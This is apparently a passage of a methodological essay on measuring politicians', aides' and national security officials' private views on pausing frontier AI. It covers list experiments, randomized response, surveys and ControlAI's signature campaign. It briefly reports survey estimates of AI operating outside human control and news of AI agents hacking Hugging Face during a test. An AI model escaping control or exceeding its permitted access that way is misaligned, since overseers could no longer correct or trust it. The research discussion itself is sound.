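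Promises of anonymity often protect respondents less than the word suggests. Jacobson and colleagues really offered legislators confidentiality, which means that researchers may know who said what but do not reveal it. They took respondents' party from administrative records instead of asking for it, so they must have been able to match replies to legislators. The questionnaire also asked for age, gender, race, ideology, years in office and type of district. With 129 replies from 44 states, or about three per state, a few of those facts together could often identify someone. A cautious legislator might notice this and answer as if the replies would become public.

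Officials still have a reason to misreport even when their answers are perfectly anonymous. An MP who knows that an advocacy group will publish the results can exaggerate her concern to raise the headline percentage, and nobody can hold her to it afterwards. None of the designs below removes this motive, because they address only the fear that someone will trace an answer to the person who gave it.

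Imai (2017), in *List Experiments*, sorts indirect methods by how they work. List experiments combine the sensitive answer with other answers, randomized response adds random noise to it, and endorsement experiments use a cue. In an endorsement experiment, everyone rates the same policy, but researchers tell a random half that a particular person or group supports it. The difference in ratings shows the endorser's influence. This could measure how much Republican legislators' support for testing AI models depends on the president's approval, but it would not show how many of them want a pause.

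### List experiments

In a list experiment, people report how many statements apply to them without saying which ones. Miller introduced the method in 1984 as the "item count technique". Blair and Imai's *List Experiments* reproduces a script in which an interviewer reads out things that might upset people, including higher gasoline taxes, million-dollar salaries for athletes and pollution by large corporations. A randomly chosen group also hears "a black family moving next door to you." Anyone in that group can include the last item in her total without revealing that it upsets her.

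A version for MPs might test support for an international pause on frontier AI. Researchers randomly divide the MPs into two groups. The first group sees four statements on unrelated subjects, and each MP reports how many she agrees with. The second group sees the same four plus a fifth, "Britain should support an international pause on the most powerful AI systems." The researchers subtract the first group's average from the second's. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, they attribute the extra 0.3 to the fifth statement and estimate that 30% of MPs agree with it.

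The estimate is valid only if MPs who favor a pause count that statement honestly ("no liars") and if adding it doesn't change how MPs respond to the other four ("no design effects"). An MP who fears that a high total looks suspicious might also leave out a harmless statement. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, developed a test that can catch some violations. If both assumptions hold, an added statement can only raise a person's total or leave it unchanged, so if the group with the longer list has clearly more very low totals than the other group, some people must have lowered their answers.

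The item count technique also fails to hide answers when a person's total is the highest or lowest possible. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) points out that a person who says yes to everything on the longer list reveals the sensitive answer. For most sensitive subjects, a total of zero is harmless because it shows that the person does not have the embarrassing trait. But where voters are frightened of AI, an official may be as anxious to hide opposition to a pause as support for one, and a total of zero would reveal that opposition.

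The greatest difficulty is precision. If each of the four ordinary statements splits MPs evenly and independently, the totals have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 1. All that spread is noise for someone trying to measure the effect of the fifth statement. Taking the standard deviation as 1 in both groups, a poll of 108 MPs with 54 in each group has a margin of error of

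1.96 × √(1 ÷ 54 + 1 ÷ 54) = 0.38

or 38 points. An estimate of 30% would be compatible with no support at all and with support from two-thirds of MPs. The purpose of the exercise is to compare the estimate with the answer to a direct question, and a margin this wide would hide most plausible differences between them.

Even if all 650 MPs took part, the margin would be about 15 points. A margin of 9 points, roughly what a direct question achieves with 108 people, would require about 1,900 MPs, almost three times as many as there are. The 504 local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed in 2023 would have given a margin of about 17 points, enough to detect only widespread concealment.

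Researchers can reduce the noise with a double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists and each group sees the sensitive statement on a different one. That would cut the margin of error for 108 MPs to about 27 points if the errors on the two lists were independent. Researchers can also choose ordinary statements so that people who agree with one tend to disagree with another, which makes the totals vary less.

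Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, proposed asking everyone the direct question as well. Researchers accept each open "yes" as true and use the list experiment only to look for hidden supporters among those who say no:

estimate = share saying yes + share saying no × (difference in average totals among those saying no)

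Suppose 40% of MPs openly support a pause, and the difference in totals among the other 60% is 0.2. The estimate is 40% + 60% × 0.2, or 52%. With 108 MPs and the same spread as before, its margin would be about 30 points, which is narrower than 38 but still too wide to be useful for a legislature.

The combined method also assumes that nobody falsely says yes. That is reasonable for drug use or racial prejudice, which few people would falsely admit to, but much less so for AI. An official with anxious voters may claim to support a pause that she privately thinks foolish, and the method would then overstate support. Aronow and colleagues offer a check. Among people who openly say yes, including the sensitive statement should raise the average total by exactly one. If the increase is much smaller, some of them may not have meant their yes. They tried their method on 1,014 online participants,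 a far larger group than in any poll of MPs.

### Randomized response and conjoint designs

Randomized response protects people by making some of the answers meaningless. Each MP privately rolls a die before answering whether she supports a pause. If it shows a one, she must say no, and if it shows a six, she must say yes. Otherwise she tells the truth. Nobody who sees a yes can be sure whether it came from the MP or the die, but the researchers know how the die behaves on average:

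share saying yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × true support

If 40% say yes, true support is about 35%. With 108 MPs, the margin of error would be about 14 points, which is much smaller than a list experiment's and perhaps small enough to be useful.

The better precision comes with less privacy. In this example, an MP who says yes has a 73% chance of being a real supporter, compared with 35% for an MP chosen at random. Researchers could force more answers to protect privacy, but forced answers carry no information about MPs' views, so the margin of error would grow. The MPs also have to trust the procedure. A politician may refuse to say yes to a pause she opposes, whatever the die shows, because she fears her answer will be made public. If enough MPs do this, the estimate of support will be too low.

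Conjoint designs hide a sensitive preference among other considerations. For an AI policy, a researcher might vary what it does (audits or a pause), how long it lasts, whether China takes part and which party proposed it. A computer combines these features at random into two packages, and the official chooses one, then does the same with several new pairs. Because the combinations are random, the researcher can compare how often officials choose packages with a pause and packages with audits, and attribute the difference to what the policy does. In *Keeping Workers Off the Ballot*, Carnes (2016) used a conjoint experiment with party leaders to study why so few working-class Americans run for office.

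When officials choose between pairs of policy packages, one who picks the package with a pause can always say that she liked its other features. The design can also show whether support for a pause depends on conditions, such as whether China joins. It gets more data from a small legislature because each member judges several pairs. If 108 MPs each judged five pairs, the margin of error for the effect of a feature with two options would be about 6 percentage points, or more if each MP's choices were correlated with one another.

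This method is limited because the official has to choose one of the packages. If she would vote against both, her choice shows only which one she dislikes less. Researchers could find that a pause with China beats a pause without China by 30 points in a legislature where nobody would vote for either. They can also ask whether she would support each package on its own, but then she has to state an opinion openly again.

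Because officials are scarce, researchers may want to experiment on the public instead. Guntermann and Lenz replicated Joshua Kertzer's work comparing elites with ordinary people and, like him, found that the two groups' political decisions and attitudes were strongly correlated. This supports testing question wording on the public. It is less useful for estimating how many officials conceal their views, because ordinary voters don't risk a primary challenge by admitting they want an AI pause.

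### An experiment on officials' attention

Researchers can also observe what officials do when they have no reason to think anyone is studying them. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country. The emails contained information about AI and invited legislators to a webinar that December.

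The researchers randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Each email told a story, provided expert information or simply described the think tank, and stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The expert emails came with fact sheets. The emails describing the think tank linked to its website and served as the control. The researchers then counted clicks on the links, registrations for the webinar and attendance at it.

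Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control and expert information raised it by 28%, a difference too small for the researchers to call stories more effective. The ethical and competitive emails did equally well. In their summary for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff add that this was true regardless of party.

Both percentages are relative increases, and neither the article's abstract nor the blog summary gives the base rate, which is the share of control offices that engaged. If 5% of control offices engaged, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 6.7%, or about 40 more offices among the 2,400 or so that received a story. If 20% engaged, the same increase would bring it to 26.8%, or about 165 more offices. These base rates are invented, but they show how much the practical effect depends on the missing figure. The 34% increase does not mean that stories won over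 a third of legislators.

The experiment avoids the main problem of the surveys, the missing data from offices that don't respond. Ignoring the emails counted as a result. Random assignment made the groups comparable, so any difference in clicks beyond chance must come from the emails. No one had to state a view, so offices had little reason to be guarded. Some of the researchers whom Vis and Stolwijk consulted object to studying politicians without their knowledge because it involves deception, though in this experiment the webinar, at least, was real.

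The drawback is that the outcome measures attention rather than belief. A legislator might click on a story about a wrongful arrest because it alarmed her, because she doubted it or because she was preparing to oppose a bill. An aide may have clicked instead. Stories and fact sheets may also be more tempting to open than a think tank's home page. The experiment did not test whether anyone changed her mind, although the blog summary calls stories "just as persuasive as expert information".

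The same limitation applies to most experiments that count officials' reactions to messages. *How Responsive are Political Elites* (Costa, 2017) combines the results of experiments on how officials respond to constituents' messages. A prompt reply to a worried constituent does not show that the official shares the worry. Researchers could make the email method a more direct test of attitudes toward restraint by offering some offices a briefing on pausing frontier AI and others a briefing on testing it. A difference in sign-ups would show which topic interested officials more, though opponents of a pause might well sign up too.

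Jacobson and colleagues' survey was a follow-up to the email experiment, which also provides some evidence about who replies to researchers writing about AI. Engagement with the emails varied with more than party. It was higher among offices in legislatures with more staff and resources, and among offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The survey's respondents did not lean toward well-resourced legislatures, averaging 0.20 on an index of staff, session length and pay, compared with 0.22 for all state legislators. They may still have been the people who had found the emails interesting.

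## Surveys of legislative staff and national security officials

Aides probably completed some of the questionnaires that researchers sent to state legislators. Researchers also survey aides directly, along with military officers, diplomats and others who advise officials. Advisers don't run for election, so they have less reason to give a popular answer, and many of them draft the policies that officials later defend. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on surveys of nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019, describes the aides who help write laws as overworked, underpaid and short of policy experience.

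The claim that aides are easier to reach than members is only partly true. LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) reports a survey sent to more than 12,000 congressional staff, of whom 525 replied. That response rate, just over 4%, is about twice what Jacobson and colleagues got from state legislators but still low enough to make nonresponse bias a serious concern. The main advantage of surveying aides is that there are so many of them. Even with this low response rate, the survey received almost as many replies as Congress has voting members (535).

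Researchers can ask aides for their own opinions, which matter if aides shape policy. They can also use aides as proxies by asking what their bosses think or what Congress will do, but even an aide who answers frankly may be wrong about these.

### National security practitioners

The most detailed recent survey of people close to government comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports what 111 national security practitioners and experts thought about AI. The work had support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely.

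The researchers recruited people through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. They sent 350 invitations and collected the 111 responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They offered each respondent $150 and promised confidentiality. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online.

Most respondents (87%) were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Of these, 47% had worked in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 17% in or for Congress. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

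The published figures combine current and former officials, who face different pressures. A retired general has no superior to offend, but a serving defense official may hesitate, even in confidence, to contradict the Pentagon strategy they work under, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

About 32% of the people invited completed the survey, a high rate for this kind of group. But the researchers did not draw the 350 names at random from a list of national security officials, so the survey is weak evidence about such officials in general. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. The results are best read as the views of national security people who work on AI.

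The researchers asked these respondents when AI would match human knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty people said AI would never reach it.

Respondents also gave dates by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance of each event. Seventeen put their dates in an impossible order, such as a later date for a 10% chance than for a 50% chance. Some respondents were evidently unused to thinking in probabilities, so the forecasts are fairly noisy.

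### Loss of control, and how its numbers changed in the retelling

The median respondent put the probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of estimates ranged from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher.

The Institute for Security and Technology misstated this result in its own publicity. Its web summary of *AI and the Future of National Security* says that 33% of respondents expected the scenario to occur, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although someone who gives a probability of 33% thinks it probably won't happen.

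Respondents apparently did not equate loss of control with mass death. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many may have been thinking of a system that escapes its operators but does limited damage.

The most widely advertised finding compares the risk of catastrophe respondents saw with the risk they would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership. In its press release for *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology announced that a majority of national security experts saw the risk as at or above their tolerance. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 people, less than a third of the full sample.

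Of those 56, about 25 put the risk in a higher range than they would accept, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it in a lower one. The researchers recorded only ranges, so the estimates of the 9 could be slightly above or below their limits. A chart heading in the report states that "most experts" place the risk above their threshold, but only 45% of this subgroup did.

### What the practitioners could say about restraint

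None of the published findings shows how many respondents would slow or pause frontier AI. A question about the balance between development speed and safety came closest. The largest group (38%) chose a balanced approach, while 32% leaned toward safety or strongly prioritized it, and 29% did the same for speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, but the difference is only three or four people. Someone who leans toward safety may want more testing without wanting slower development.

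Respondents also said which kind of AI they thought developers should prioritize. Only 10% chose general-purpose systems with high autonomy, the kind that most worries people who want a pause. The other 90% may have thought narrower tools would be more useful to the military, and did not necessarily want to stop anyone from building highly autonomous general-purpose systems.

Most respondents (61%) favored arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 96% said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are limits on what governments do with AI, so an official could support them and still want American companies to develop better models as fast as possible.

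Support for restraint cannot be inferred from answers to the tolerance question. An official who thinks that pursuing AI leadership carries more risk than society should accept may still favor pursuing it, because she believes that better safeguards could reduce the risk or that the danger would be just as great if China led instead. The researchers would have had to ask about support for restraint separately.

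Fear of AI can even be a reason to speed up, because an official who fears an enemy's AI may want her own side to have a better one. Misuse by adversaries was the threat respondents most often ranked in their top three (72%), well ahead of humans gradually ceding agency to AI (39%). Many also complained that slow procurement was holding back the American military's use of AI.

The survey closed just before news broke that AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. Respondents might answer differently now.

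### What congressional aides expect to pass

Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, and LSG, a public affairs firm, regularly survey senior congressional aides for *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. In an early edition, 13% of aides thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year. In February 2024, 14% did. In the April 2026 edition, 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ended.

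These three numbers cannot be read as a trend, because the aides were considering different lengths of time and a "framework" may differ from "regulation". By 2026, a federal framework could have meant preemption, which would remove state rules. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) found that 25% of aides (38% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats) thought Congress was likely to preempt state AI rules in 2026.

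The February 2024 edition had 118 respondents, who were chiefs of staff, legislative directors, communications directors, press secretaries and staff directors, and other editions had 135 to 173. The slides with the 13% and 11% figures don't include a sample size. Punchbowl News invites senior staffers to sign up on its website and promises them anonymity, so the respondents are volunteers and probably readers of the site. Even if each of the 118 worked for a different member, they would cover 22% of Congress.

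Expecting a bill to fail is different from opposing it. In some cases, Punchbowl News asked aides both whether their member supported a proposal and whether it would pass. The first two rows of the table come from the February 2024 edition, and the last row comes from the early edition.

| Legislation | Aides whose member supported it | Aides who thought it likely to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tax package | 80% | 77% |
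| Border security package | 39% | 5% |
| AI legislation | 63% (said their member thought it important to prioritize) | 13% |

Among Democratic aides, 69% said that their member supported the border package, yet only 6% expected it to pass. A forecast of failure was therefore no sign of opposition. The same goes for AI, where aides' low expectations coexisted with reports that most members considered legislation on AI risks important. (Calling legislation important is weaker than supporting a bill, since it commits the member to no particular text.)

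Bills that many members like can fail because party leaders never schedule a vote, supporters disagree about details, or time runs out. Aides' forecasts are therefore mainly evidence about such constraints. They still matter for restraint, because a member who thinks a pause cannot pass has little reason to work for it. If many members privately sympathized with a pause but each thought the others opposed it, their pessimism could keep it from passing.

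The forecasts deserve some skepticism. In the February 2024 edition, 83% of aides expected Democrats to control the House after that year's elections, but Republicans kept it. 98% of Democratic aides and 37% of Republican aides also predicted that the Democratic candidate would win the presidency. Both groups followed the same news, so hope or party loyalty probably influenced some of the answers. The same may be true of forecasts about AI. In April 2026, 18% of Republican aides and 5% of Democratic aides thought a federal framework was likely to pass, but Republican aides may also have known more about their leaders' plans, since their party controlled Congress.

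### Aides' own views on who should regulate

The CNCT Capitol Pulse survey asked congressional aides for their own views. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of respondents favored combined federal and state AI regulation, 37% favored federal regulation alone, 3% wanted only state regulation, and 3% wanted regulation by executive order. HillFaith, a website for congressional staff, does not disclose the sample size, the dates or how the pollster recruited respondents.

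The four answers add up to 100%, so the results include no aides who wanted no regulation or had no opinion. The 57% therefore reflects which governments aides think should regulate AI, given that some government will. It is not evidence that they support strict rules, let alone slowing AI.

Republican aides favored the mix about as often as Democratic aides did (57.5% and 57%), although President Trump was pressing for federal control alone. Because the Republican aides answered against that pressure, their answers were probably sincere. However, the number of respondents is unknown, so these figures could reflect the opinions of a few dozen people.

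### Whether aides can speak for their members

Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* is based on a survey of senior aides, although its headline refers to lawmakers. Treating the aides' answers as lawmakers' views is reasonable only if aides know what their members want.

There is good evidence that congressional aides misjudge their constituents' opinions. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked senior staff in 2016 what their constituents thought about several policies, including raising the minimum wage and repealing the Affordable Care Act. They found systematic errors in the answers.

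These errors concern constituents' opinions, so they do not show whether aides judge their own members accurately. An aide has to estimate the opinions of hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom never contact the office. In *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues describe offices that learn about opinion from incoming messages and by approaching stakeholders, and neither source is likely to be representative. By contrast, a chief of staff speaks to her boss constantly and may hear what the boss says in private.

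How well aides know their members' views probably depends on the issue. A legislative director will know her member's position on a tax bill about to reach the floor, but she may never have discussed an AI pause with the member, who may not have decided what she thinks. If asked for the member's view, the aide might say she doesn't know, repeat the member's public line, or assume that the member agrees with her.

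The last of these would bias the results in a predictable way. If a share k of aides know their member's view and the rest report their own, then

reported support = k × support among members + (1 − k) × support among aides

Suppose 30% of members and 50% of aides favor a pause, and aides who don't know their member's view report their own instead. If nine in ten aides know their member's view, reported support is 32%, close to the true figure. If only three in ten know, reported support is 44%, and the survey mostly measures the aides' own views.

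Pollsters could check how accurately aides report members' views by asking both the same question in confidence and comparing the answers within each office. Comparing aides' reports with members' later votes would be easier, but a vote reflects party pressure as well as belief, so an aide who correctly described her boss's private view could appear to be wrong.

Aides' mistakes about constituents also matter because the pressure a legislator feels from voters depends on what she thinks they want, and she gets some of that impression from her staff. If her aides underestimate how many constituents want AI slowed, she may stay silent on a pause that she privately favors and that her voters would have welcomed.

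## Interviews, private briefings and signed statements

In an interview, a researcher can ask an official what she means by an AI pause, why she wants one, and what would change her mind. A questionnaire gives her no room to explain her answers, and an aide who reports her views may be guessing. Campaigners who brief politicians in private hear some of the same things an interviewer would, and may also ask the politicians to sign a statement. The largest such effort on AI risk is by ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. By May 2026 it had collected signatures from 125 British parliamentarians on a statement that supports regulation but does not mention slowing AI down.

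### How an interview study works

Researchers rarely interview a random sample of officials, because too few would agree. They pick people for what they know and ask each one to suggest others, which is called snowball sampling. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), researchers used their own networks, snowball sampling and direct invitations to find 14 experts in AI regulation and design at European universities and public institutions. They based the sample size on saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes.

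Saturation is a sensible rule for collecting reasons but a poor one for estimating how common a view is. If the 14 had been a random sample, a view held by one expert in ten would have had a 77% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁴) of coming up at least once. But if seven of the 14 held a view, the margin of error would be 26 percentage points even with random sampling, and no formula gives the margin for people found through friends of friends.

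Before an interview, the researcher and the official agree on what the researcher may publish. The official may speak under her own name, anonymously as "a committee chair", or only to inform the researcher's understanding. Stricter confidentiality should make her more candid, but it also makes her statements harder to check. In CCJ's *State Legislators Share Insights on Local AI Regulation*, four legislators from Texas, Illinois, Connecticut and Alaska spoke under their own names, which leaves their answers as open to position taking as a speech.

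Most researchers work from a fixed list of questions and add follow-ups. If a legislator says she supports a pause, the researcher can ask whether she means a pause on new data centers or on training more capable models, and under what conditions she would want it. *Two Means to an End Goal* also had participants sort 40 cards that described ways of explaining or contesting AI decisions. A similar exercise with proposed AI laws could show whether officials think an audit requirement would slow development, which matters if they use "regulate" and "slow down" interchangeably.

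The researchers then code the transcripts, labeling passages to compare what different people said. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), a study of policymakers' views on using AI to match people with housing, drew on 14 hours of interview audio. An AI expert and a social work expert separately coded some transcripts, met to resolve their differences, and wrote a codebook of agreed labels. They repeated this on further transcripts and reached consensus after three rounds. The AI expert then coded the rest alone.

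Other researchers measure how often coders agree before any discussion. Simple percentages can mislead when a label is rare, as "wants AI slowed" probably would be. Suppose two coders each apply it to 10 of 100 passages, but only 5 of those passages are the same. They agree on 90 passages, which sounds excellent. Two people applying the label at random at that rate would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

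kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders do not share a clear idea of what counts as wanting to slow AI down.

Academic interviews that ask policymakers about extinction or a pause are hard to find. Most interview studies published since 2024 concern particular uses of AI or the design of rules. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026), a study of Nigeria based on interviews and focus groups, comes closer to measuring general attitudes. Its researchers sorted responses into optimistic, cautious and skeptical views of AI governance to supplement their coding by theme. But someone who doubts that the state can enforce AI rules and someone who thinks rules are unnecessary could both count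 as skeptical. *Regulating AI* (2026) studies American state policymakers through the published reports of AI committees, but members' private views may differ from what their committee was willing to publish.

### ControlAI's briefings as a data set

With so little academic work, ControlAI's meetings are the nearest thing to a large interview study of politicians on extinction risk. Its staff held them to win support and recorded the results as campaigners would. García Martínez, who leads the group's work with British parliamentarians, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. Fourteen briefings were for lawmakers' staff alone.

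An evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the fullest count of the results. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI reported more than 160 meetings and 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not backed the campaign before meeting its staff later signed.

The evaluators disclose that they are not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft. The evaluators concluded that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. These ties don't make the counts wrong, and most signatories' names are public, but nobody outside the campaign can check the conversion rate.

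The 48.5% also accounts for fewer signatures than it seems to. If all 160 meetings counted toward it, they would have produced about 78 signatures. Unless several politicians often attended the same meeting, the other 47 or so people must have signed some other way, such as by email or before the meeting started. The evaluators attribute only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents alone.

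### What the signatories endorsed

The statement has three parts, which ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* prints in full. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." That is true whatever a signatory believes about extinction, so signing shows that a politician is at least willing to have her name beside the warning, but not that she shares it.

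In the second part, the signatories praise specialized AI for its help with science and medicine, then state as their own view that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security." In the third, they say that Britain can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems."

The text does not mention a pause, a cap or a ban. Some signatories clearly want to prevent superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, for example, later introduced a bill against it that ControlAI had drawn up, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports. But other signatories could agree that superintelligence would compromise global security and still believe that strict testing would keep companies from building anything so dangerous, or that superintelligence is too distant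 to need a ban.

Baroness Berger, a member of the Lords and prominent supporter of the campaign, signed the same statement as Sobel and wants more AI development in Britain. She told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*) that success would mean "serious and significant investment" in British AI capabilities, along with guardrails and formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat.

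ControlAI's position goes further than its British statement. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, says in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) that countries should prohibit developing superintelligence. García Martínez writes that as parliamentarians came to understand the issue, her conversations with them moved toward prohibition. Readers who know ControlAI's position could easily assume that all 125 signatories share it.

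In Canada, ControlAI does ask politicians to support restraint. Its *Campaign Statement* there calls for an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI." AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports more than 30 supporters. The campaign's page lists only 13 names, but one of them, Martin Champoux, signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", so most of the 30 are apparently Bloc MPs he signed for. His signature is good evidence of the party's position but weak evidence of what each of its MPs believes.

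ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. Thirteen signatures from 120 briefings would be about 11%, far below the British rate. A ban may be harder to support than regulation, but the Canadian campaign is also newer, and the two percentages measure different things. ControlAI could have tested how much the wording matters by showing the British statement to a random half of the politicians it met and the Canadian one to the rest.

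### What a signature can show

Politicians who give ControlAI 45 minutes are probably unusually interested in the subject. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI and later wrote to others without an introduction, following up repeatedly with those who did not reply. Neither she nor the evaluators report how many people ControlAI contacted, so the conversion rate has the same weakness as a survey with an unknown response rate. Half of those who agreed to meet signed, but parliamentarians who thought the subject silly could easily avoid meeting.

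The lawmakers who did meet ControlAI usually saw two of its staff, who asked them for something. García Martínez (2025) warns in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentarians are typically polite and won't say a meeting was a waste of time. She therefore looks for "tangible signals", above all a signature. A signature is better evidence than a compliment because it is public and the signatory may have to explain it. But a polite person can also sign to please visitors, particularly when signing carries no further commitment.

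The briefings also gave politicians reasons to sign that were unrelated to whether AI is dangerous. ControlAI's staff showed them a YouGov poll, commissioned by the group, in which 79% of the British public supported creating an AI regulator and 87% supported making developers prove their systems safe before release. An MP could therefore sign because voters favoured regulation, without having become more worried about AI.

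Signing put few votes at risk, and party whips weren't keeping count. Members of the Lords don't face election, so they had no votes to gain or lose by signing. That arguably makes a peer's signature better evidence of sincere belief than an MP's, although the people in the room could influence both peers and MPs.

The evaluators nevertheless consider the request demanding, because signatories were publicly backing specific and somewhat controversial regulation on a technical subject. When the campaign began, the only sitting legislator the evaluators could find who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk was the US congressman Ted Lieu. García Martínez adds that the staff and MPs who first saw the text predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

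Their prediction was wrong, which is one of the campaign's more useful findings. Politicians were evidently less afraid of the word than people around them supposed. The policy they endorsed was milder. It asked the government to keep a promise, although a Labour MP who endorsed it was still putting mild pressure on her own party. In December 2025 the department responsible for AI told Friedman that a range of existing rules already regulated AI.

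Critics have argued that signatures are easy to get. *the spectre haunting the ai safety community*, a LessWrong post, presents ControlAI's campaign as a success. One commenter on the post counted 35 MPs among the 112 signatories at the time. The commenter noted that 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion about AI chatbots harming children, and suggested that a fair number of MPs dislike AI in general and will sign something against it. The commenter also searched for what five randomly chosen signatory MPs had said about AI. Ben Lake had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and the climate impact of data centers.

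Five people are too few to support a percentage, and a web search can miss things. But the evaluators' own figures are consistent with the search results. They credit the briefings with 20 public statements on extinction risk from superintelligence, or at most one for every six signatories. Most signatories had not repeated the message in public, as one would expect if many of them mildly agreed with it but cared more about other things. ControlAI's side replied in the comments that the post was meant to show only that experts had been wrong to say politicians could not hear about extinction, and the signatures do support that narrower claim.

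### The missing control group

The evaluators admit they cannot tell whether some signatories would have supported the statement without a briefing, because media coverage of AI was growing throughout the campaign. They still consider ControlAI the major cause of the support, arguing that parliamentarians had spoken out this strongly about extinction only in Britain.

ControlAI could have tested this by randomly choosing which parliamentarians to invite to a briefing first and sending everyone the statement six months later. Any difference in signatures between the two groups beyond chance would then come from the invitations. The test would probably understate their effect, since some parliamentarians still waiting for an invitation would hear about the campaign from colleagues who had been briefed.

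García Martínez describes this kind of spread. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because signing felt riskier when nobody else had. Support then grew steadily until it reached 40 or 50, after which existing supporters made introductions and each new signature took less effort. In May 2025 she reported having met about 70 lawmakers, one in three of whom had signed. The overall rate reported a year later was 48.5%. If both rates were calculated the same way, which is doubtful, about 60% of the lawmakers ControlAI met during that year must have signed.

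The faster growth may have come from politicians who were already privately worried and were waiting for others to sign, which would fit Kuran's account of preference falsification. Or the new signatories may have had no particular view and followed colleagues they trusted. A better pitch and more alarming news could also have helped. Asking each politician before the briefing, in confidence, to estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe would have helped to distinguish those who were already worried from those who followed colleagues.

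### How many parliamentarians signed

The evaluators write that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. With 125 signatories, that percentage implies a total of about 1,404, roughly the membership of the Commons and the Lords, but 32 of the signatories sit in neither. The denominator should also have included the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had 129, 60 and 90 members at the time, bringing it to about 1,683.

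| Group | Signatories | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons (names on ControlAI's page) | 44 | 650 | 6.8% |
| Commons and Lords | 93 | about 1,404 | 6.6% |
| Devolved legislatures | 32 | 279 | 11.5% |
| All | 125 | about 1,683 | 7.4% |

The error makes little difference overall, but it hides the fact that support was considerably more common in the devolved legislatures, whose members have less say over national AI policy.

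Counting every kind of parliamentarian together also makes ControlAI's campaign look faster than it was at recruiting MPs. The evaluators calculate that it recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, roughly as many as the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership that signed up 87 MPs in about a year. But ControlAI's Westminster signatories were almost evenly split between the Commons and the Lords, and it recruited only about 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that the evaluators describe as half as fast, recruited MPs at about the same rate, signing up 192 in five and a half years. ControlAI's result is still respectable, since its subject was much less familiar.

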